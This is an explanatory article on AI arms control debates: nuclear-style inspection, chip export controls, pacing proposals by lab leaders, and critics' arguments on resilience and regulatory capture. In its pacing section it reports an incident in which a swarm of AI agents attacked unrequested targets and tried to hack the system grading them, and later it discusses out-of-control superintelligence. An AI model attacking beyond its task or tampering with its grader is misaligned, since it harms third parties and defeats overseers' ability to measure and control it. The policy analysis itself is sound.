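# Political objections to AI arms control

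## What is AI arms control, and who objects to it?

AI arms control means agreements or rules, usually between states, that limit the building, spread or pace of advanced artificial intelligence and include some check on compliance. The name and much of the thinking come from nuclear arms control. In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. By the end of November 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both calling for limits on the systems their own companies build.

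Some critics of these ideas think that controls would make society more fragile or do more harm than good. Others think controls would favor the leading companies, and many doubt that the United States and China would keep an agreement. The proposals differ a good deal, and each objection applies to some kinds of control more than others.

### The nuclear model

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is a bargain between unequal parties. Five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to help anyone else acquire such weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection, and in return keeps the right to civil nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea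 joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The IAEA, which dates from 1957, does the checking, and much of its work resembles an audit. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. For each accounting period, inspectors compare what ought to be on a site with what they can measure there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

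A small difference is normal because no measurement is exact, but a large one may mean that someone has diverted material to a weapon. The agency judges the size of a difference against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, and in states that have accepted an additional protocol they can ask to see places beyond the declared sites.

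The agency cannot punish states itself. If its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of the five nuclear-weapon states vetoes them. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how this worked with Iran. Inspectors found that a secret programme had violated the treaty, the agency reported Iran to the Council, and sanctions led to the negotiations that produced the Iran nuclear deal. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. When the equivalent body for chemical weapons found Syria in breach in 2021, Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Council. Wasil still thinks inspection is worth having because it gives governments information they can trust, but the large powers decide whether to act on that information.

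Almost all IAEA inspections take place in states without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states voluntarily admit the agency to some civil sites, but it does not count their warheads. Limits on the American and Soviet arsenals came from separate treaties between those two governments, beginning with the SALT agreements of 1972. An "IAEA for AI" that inspected the leading developers would therefore go further than the IAEA does.

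### What the AI equivalents would be

Most parts of the nuclear system have a proposed counterpart.

| Nuclear control | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Accounts of uranium and plutonium | Registers of advanced chips and of the data centres that house them |
| Inspection of reactors and enrichment plants | Inspection of data centres, and outside evaluators inside companies |
| Licences for nuclear plants and exports | Licences to train the largest models, and export licences for chips |
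| Secrecy about weapon designs | Limits on open-weight release |
| Referral to the Security Council | No agreed counterpart |

Chips play the role in AI arms control that uranium plays in nuclear arms control, because the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. Anthropic, in its scenarios for the US–China contest in 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, track chips and check what their owners use them for. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are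 and how long they run can calculate the upper limit on any training run there. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can do at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in thirty days.

The ceiling does not show what the chips were used for, and they could equally have been answering customers' questions. This is the main difficulty of verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that frontier models are developed in data centres with little outside visibility, whereas inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant. According to the draft agreement, its scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but new capabilities or methods of development could weaken it.

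Open-weight models have no good nuclear parallel. Anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters ("weights"), and the developer cannot take them back. Openness helps people who defend computer networks and keeps a few companies from monopolising AI. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* observes that it can also put dangerous tools beyond any company's power to monitor or recall. A chip register would do little about a model that is already on thousands of hard drives, so anyone who wants to control such models has to act before release.

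### An international inspectorate

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, is the best-known proposal for an IAEA for AI. It concerns superintelligence, defined as AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would make this oversight more practical. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the regime, and individual countries could then put it into law. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

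The 2023 text said that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should stay free of licences and audits, so the burden on open development would depend on where the threshold was set. It also said that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, because that would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even this might fail. Quartz reported at the time that Altman had separately called for an agency to license the development of large-scale models.

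Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested a looser version in May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) describes a US-led body that would include China and could resemble the IAEA. One way to build it would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject global AI governance.

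In July Altman proposed an international forum, again US-led, that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. SiliconANGLE lists the IAEA among his models, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards. Offering access in exchange for compliance resembles the NPT's bargain more closely than anything in the 2023 text does. It also means that the countries that control the technology could withhold access to it.

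### Nonproliferation

Nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Unlike an inspectorate, it doesn't need the consent of those it shuts out, and a government that controls a scarce input can begin alone. American restrictions on chip exports to China are the main example. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told US senators that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. By then, Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

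Governments can also restrict the models themselves. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Open-weight models are harder to restrict, since the United States does not control every developer. Axios reported that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance that summer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by calling for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but he did not call for a blanket ban on open weights.

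### Limits on the leaders themselves

Export controls don't limit how fast the leading AI companies, known in the industry as frontier labs, can develop their systems. Another group of proposals would bind these companies through what is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced development, either by one company or by agreement among several companies or states. OpenAI's founders proposed a form of pacing in 2023, an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow in a year, but it drew less attention than their proposal for an inspectorate.

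On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development as AI automates more of that development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

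Amodei went further on 12 September. In January he had held that slowing AI was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

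His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the lab trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
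3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

Pacing here means that companies take the time to make models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that training halts. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures researchers now need to study. He thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step is a way to check promises about speed, but does not set any speed.

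*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published at the end of November, supplied some of the missing limits. It outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The sequel restates the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei's plan therefore combines pacing with nonproliferation, so objections to either apply to it.

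Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, hours later, on 30 November. It opens with the claim that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose two principles. The first, as quoted by Downes (2026) in a commentary with the same title, is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that progress past each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, so Downes reads the proposal as a way of saying that there are no limits.

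Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub> )

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor on perplexity. Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They leave open where it should lie, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An arms control agreement would have to settle all of these.

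### The critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* at Princeton, oppose nonproliferation and would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, written with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses their idea that the outside world already limits the pace, since a self-driving car, for example, has to fail on real roads before it improves, and people may be reluctant to be its test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose regulation as such, and their essay supports measures such as incident reporting.

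Some advocates of open source worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, warn that requiring licences for model development would lead to it. Both have said that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave research alone. Their position allows many domestic laws on AI, but not a requirement to get a licence before training a model.

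Accelerationists object more broadly, holding that AI should develop as fast as possible and that slowing it is the greater danger. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 that delay causes deaths which AI would have prevented. Some executives favour a similar policy for more commercial reasons. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said of the September proposals that "we don't need any new laws", since market forces already push companies towards safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants each lab to set its own pace, and points to the liability that companies face for harm. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports both statements. Companies do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents, however. In the same week of July, OpenAI backed Huang's letter supporting open weights and endorsed the pacing letter.

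Scholars of international relations tend to doubt the idea of a single world body more than the aim of arms control. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts a "regime complex", meaning several institutions rather than one, with separate and partly overlapping tasks. Someone with this view can support a narrow agreement on testing or incident reports and still think an IAEA for AI is unrealistic.

Other critics want firmer public control than the labs have offered. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but proposes a structure that would let the companies hold safety talks.

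## Is it safer to keep powerful AI in few hands?

Supporters of nonproliferation argue that a government can watch a handful of AI developers but not thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would make sense if AI were about to become a superintelligence that people might lose control of, but they don't expect that. They think AI will remain a tool, as electricity and the internet did, and that its main dangers will come from the people who use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that keeping such a tool scarce leaves society less able to cope with its misuse.

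### Why scarcity might be fragile

The argument begins with the spread of know-how, since many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A state or a rich company can afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licence requirement, and inspectors will find training runs harder to monitor as they need less equipment. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce therefore has to impose harsher restrictions over time.

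While the restrictions hold, fewer companies supply models, and more hospitals, banks and public offices depend on each one. A flaw in one model then affects everything built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the worms of the 2000s, self-copying programs that spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They add that only researchers inside the permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

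They also think that relying on scarcity draws attention away from other defences. If someone then leaks a model's weights, or an adversary learns to train its own, few other defences are in place. A single technical breakthrough that makes training much cheaper could also end the scarcity.

The Windows comparison is the weakest part of this argument. Windows became dominant without any nonproliferation policy, and a popular open-weight model can create the same dependence. A company that runs a closed model can also correct a flaw for all its customers at once, which nobody can do for copies on private machines. The worry about relying on one barrier is still valid without the comparison.

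### "Extraordinary" intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effect on jobs has so far been ordinary. He thinks its cyber and biological risks are not, and that they justify "extraordinary" regulation of what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it

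- rests on anticipated harm, especially where a less restrictive remedy exists;
- limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. They think voluntary evaluation of models before release needs relatively little, and they say it could give defenders time to prepare. They call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree. They object to what a government would have to do next if it really meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, and decide which models companies may release. They ask supporters of such measures where they would stop.

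Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but Kapoor and Narayanan think it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Its core techniques are well known, and adversaries can match the leading models within months, so restriction can delay them by a few months at most.

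Their main precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for its own use and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They also mention a counterexample, the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Encryption suits their argument because it mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers or defenders, depending on who reaches a flaw first.

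### What resilience would involve

In cybersecurity, resilience means making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. When worms spread across the early internet, software companies redesigned browsers and operating systems, distributed fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. They also adopted tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan say fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

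They put little trust in safeguards inside a model for the same reason. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email filter or browser warning can catch the fraud later, whoever wrote the message.

They admit that the earlier transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk. They propose that experts use AI to attack such systems and report the flaws, and that rewards for reporting flaws extend beyond technology companies' own products.

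One of their proposals against biological weapons is better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens, and check who the customer is when it finds a match. Someone with instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so refusing the order can stop an attack whether the plan came from AI or a textbook. Their other proposals include tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps.

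DNA screening also restricts access, and one careless supplier weakens it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this restriction because the material is physical and the screening happens close to the potential harm. They object to restricting access to AI models, which have many harmless uses.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

An illustrative example shows how falling costs wear down a restriction. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train a model with some dangerous ability, and the cost of reaching that same ability falls threefold every year. After *t* years,

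cost = $100 million / 3<sup>*t*</sup>

The cost is about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited paper, estimated a rate close to this one. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $1.6 million after four years. The estimated halving times ranged from 5 to 14 months, which would put the four-year cost anywhere between about $130,000 and $9 million. The data stop before today's training methods and leave out savings from cheaper chips.

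The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps shrinking, whereas a first nuclear bomb needs roughly as much uranium-235 as it did decades ago. But each year's best model still takes a great deal of compute, so a shortage of chips could keep a rival from the newest capabilities even while older ones spread.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Measurements from late 2026 support the claim that restriction delays wider access to powerful AI by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open source, and Kapoor is a senior fellow there. Epoch AI measured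 cybersecurity skills separately, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag.

| What was compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's general index, average | about 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of task completed | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
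| Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model) | 6–7 months | Barry |

Such figures depend on the benchmarks used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, since each benchmark belongs to a particular period. They still judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

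### Are chips a bottleneck after all?

The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is harder to defend. China has money and skilled engineers, yet its companies cannot get enough chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could draw, then combined this with figures on Huawei's chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

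The gap between the United States and China is larger still. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and think export controls make it unlikely to catch up. One constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly three times to nine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

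Chinese models stayed only months behind despite this shortage partly because companies can use chips without owning them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, put the foreign computing power that China rents at about one million H100-equivalents and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the computing power at Horinger. Uranium inspectors don't have to deal with remote use, because nobody can enrich uranium for a bomb over the internet.

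The US government issued a rule to restrict this renting in November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, about the capacity of 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need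 licences as well, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule abolished an export category for AI model weights, which came from a January 2025 scheme that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. Washington has tightened control over chips and loosened it over models. Mozilla reports that the government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Controls have not spread to everything, which Kapoor and Narayanan feared might happen, but chip controls have grown much as the two predicted. Export limits led to smuggling, a crackdown on smuggling made renting chips more popular, and the government then restricted renting.

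Chinese companies can also get round the chip shortage by distilling American models. A US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that American companies began to police distillation more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In internal discussions in October, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible.

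Parekh also reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had obtained the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power abroad and has dropped a $150 million deal for more in Indonesia. The controls therefore seem to hurt, but it is too early to know how much they will slow Chinese models. The DeepSeek estimate is an informal guess that reached the public third-hand. If it is right, closing off distillation would add three to six months, which is about what Kapoor and Narayanan said restriction could achieve.

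### What a few months are worth

A lag of a few months can leave open-weight models far behind closed ones. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, and a lag of nine months would raise this to about 3.1 times. If open-weight models stay six months behind in cybersecurity, then each time a new attacking skill appears, defenders who can use closed models get six months to look for flaws before open-weight models have it.

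They may not use the time. Raschka made his calculation after a day of announcements about cryptography in early December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. Replacing the encryption in banks, telephones and government systems takes years, so there would not be enough time if an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses about three months later. The real interval may be longer, because the companies' unreleased models are ahead of those Raschka compared. Even so, the delay would mainly help those who had already begun to replace their encryption, so its value depends on resilience.

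The problem with resilience is that governments have not paid for it, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It would require legislators to find the money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools to act on the warnings they receive. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow American policymaking, and say that restrictions on AI companies look attractive because the executive branch can impose them alone.

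This weakens their comparison. They judge nonproliferation by how it would work in practice, with smugglers and cheaper training, but judge resilience largely by how it would work if governments became better at policymaking. They say resilience would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation but don't estimate the cost of either. A government that doubts it can protect every hospital in time has some reason to want a delay as well.

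### If the AI itself is the danger

Everything so far assumes that the threat comes from people who misuse AI. If a model might act against everyone's wishes, wide distribution looks much worse, because each developer or user with a powerful copy might lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that open-source AI would help society manage a normal technology but "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence", a tension they call inescapable.

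They respond by sorting resilience measures by how much their benefits depend on the forecast being right. Early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help in any future. Open model releases and competition among regulators would help if AI is a normal technology but might do harm if it isn't. They recommend cautiously pursuing this second group as well for now, while governments become better prepared to change course.

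Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that stay harmless if their main assumptions prove wrong. Open weights fit that advice badly, because nobody can recall a model after its release. A government could still stop the next release, but only if it recognised the danger before the developer published the model.

They give two reasons for accepting the risk. They call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend, "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They also expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. If one does reach an important job, the defences that stop human attackers should also help against it.

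Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both points in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is about as capable as people, since they give people time to find something better. But he expects AI to improve itself well beyond that level within two to ten years. He compares the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour to using a good password against a determined foreign intelligence service. Such a service can get in by other means, and it is safer not to have it as an enemy.

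Alexander also thinks the category of speculative risk is confused. Narayanan and Kapoor offer nuclear war as a risk that is not speculative, yet forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent. Alexander gives the example of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people dismissed the danger because predicting a global outbreak still required unproven assumptions. He thinks someone who is very uncertain about a danger should not act as if it were absent. His argument counters the suggestion that governments can wait for firmer evidence without much harm, though it doesn't show that AI will escape control.

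The two camps are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that rapid capability gains would be dangerous if a company made them in secret. They all support transparency, independent audits and more expertise in government, none of which requires keeping AI in few hands.

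According to the same statement, the "normal technology" view would fail if "strong AGI" arrived within a decade. Strong AGI means systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think such systems could come only from long experience in the real world, which would limit how quickly they could arrive.

### Which premises has 2026 strained?

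Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of cryptography results that one of its models had found, with machine-checked proofs. This kind of mathematics needs no trials on patients or roads, so the results don't show whether the need for real-world trials will slow AI in other fields. But they do weaken the expectation that AI will mostly remain an aid to human researchers.

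The premise about self-improvement is also in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The speed-up Amodei described in September is less than full automation of AI research and fits the gradual increase they predicted, but Alexander expects a rapid acceleration to begin the same way. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident described earlier is more direct evidence against their belief that organisations will catch bad behaviour in low-stakes settings, since the agents attacked targets that nobody had chosen.

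Their view of reliability has held up better. Epoch AI tested whether six models could replace its staff by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet replace them.

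## Would controls protect the public or the leading companies?

Companies that have powerful AI benefit when it is scarce. Since 2023, some critics have argued that executives who warn about AI are protecting their own market, and that safety rules would lead to regulatory capture.

### The accusation

In a 2023 post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying on a massive scale and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann quotes the post in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.

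LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack that it said involved almost no human oversight. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, also accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

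By June 2026 LeCun had left Meta, and Washington had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. This time the restriction hurt Anthropic, and he opposed it too. He compared it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). At the UN's Open Source Week he called limits on access "medieval obscurantism", in a speech transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). His main worry in the speech is that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants made by a handful of companies, and he wants many different assistants for the same reason he wants many newspapers.

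That worry holds whatever the executives' motives are. His claim in the same speech that the dangers are "very widely overstated" is less convincing. He said language models are smart only in coding and mathematics, but hacking depends heavily on code.

In an October 2023 interview, Andrew Ng called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and said some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he supports "thoughtful regulation". In a letter to his readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng praised the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover particular uses, such as sorting job applications, but objected to its reporting requirements for companies that build general-purpose models. He also saw motives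 besides profit, since some Americans wanted to slow open source to keep it from adversaries.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the risk of extinction, which doesn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by large companies. Elon Musk told Ng that the risk came from supercomputers that cost billions, "not some startup in a garage".

### How a safety rule can keep competitors out

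Some compliance costs are roughly the same for every company, so they weigh more heavily on small ones. If a licence required $20 million of audits, security and legal work a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the licence, and a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* makes the same point about the plans that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published in the summer of 2026. Their companies already have the lawyers, technical staff and government contacts that certification would require.

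A threshold can remove most of this burden. If the licence applies only to developers whose training runs cost at least $1 billion, the start-up pays nothing, and for a company that trains one such model a year, the licence adds at most 2 per cent to the cost of the run. All three executives want rules only for the most powerful models. But legislators would have to keep the threshold up to date. If they define it as a fixed number of arithmetic operations, it will cover more companies every year as chips get cheaper.

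Other rules require something open-weight developers cannot do. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. A law requiring every developer to be able to recall its models would therefore ban open-weight release without mentioning it. Legislators can avoid this by limiting such requirements to copies the developer controls. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, limited its shutdown requirement in this way.

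In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies in the rest of the headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and it was the only one of the three leading labs that didn't eventually sign Nvidia's letter.

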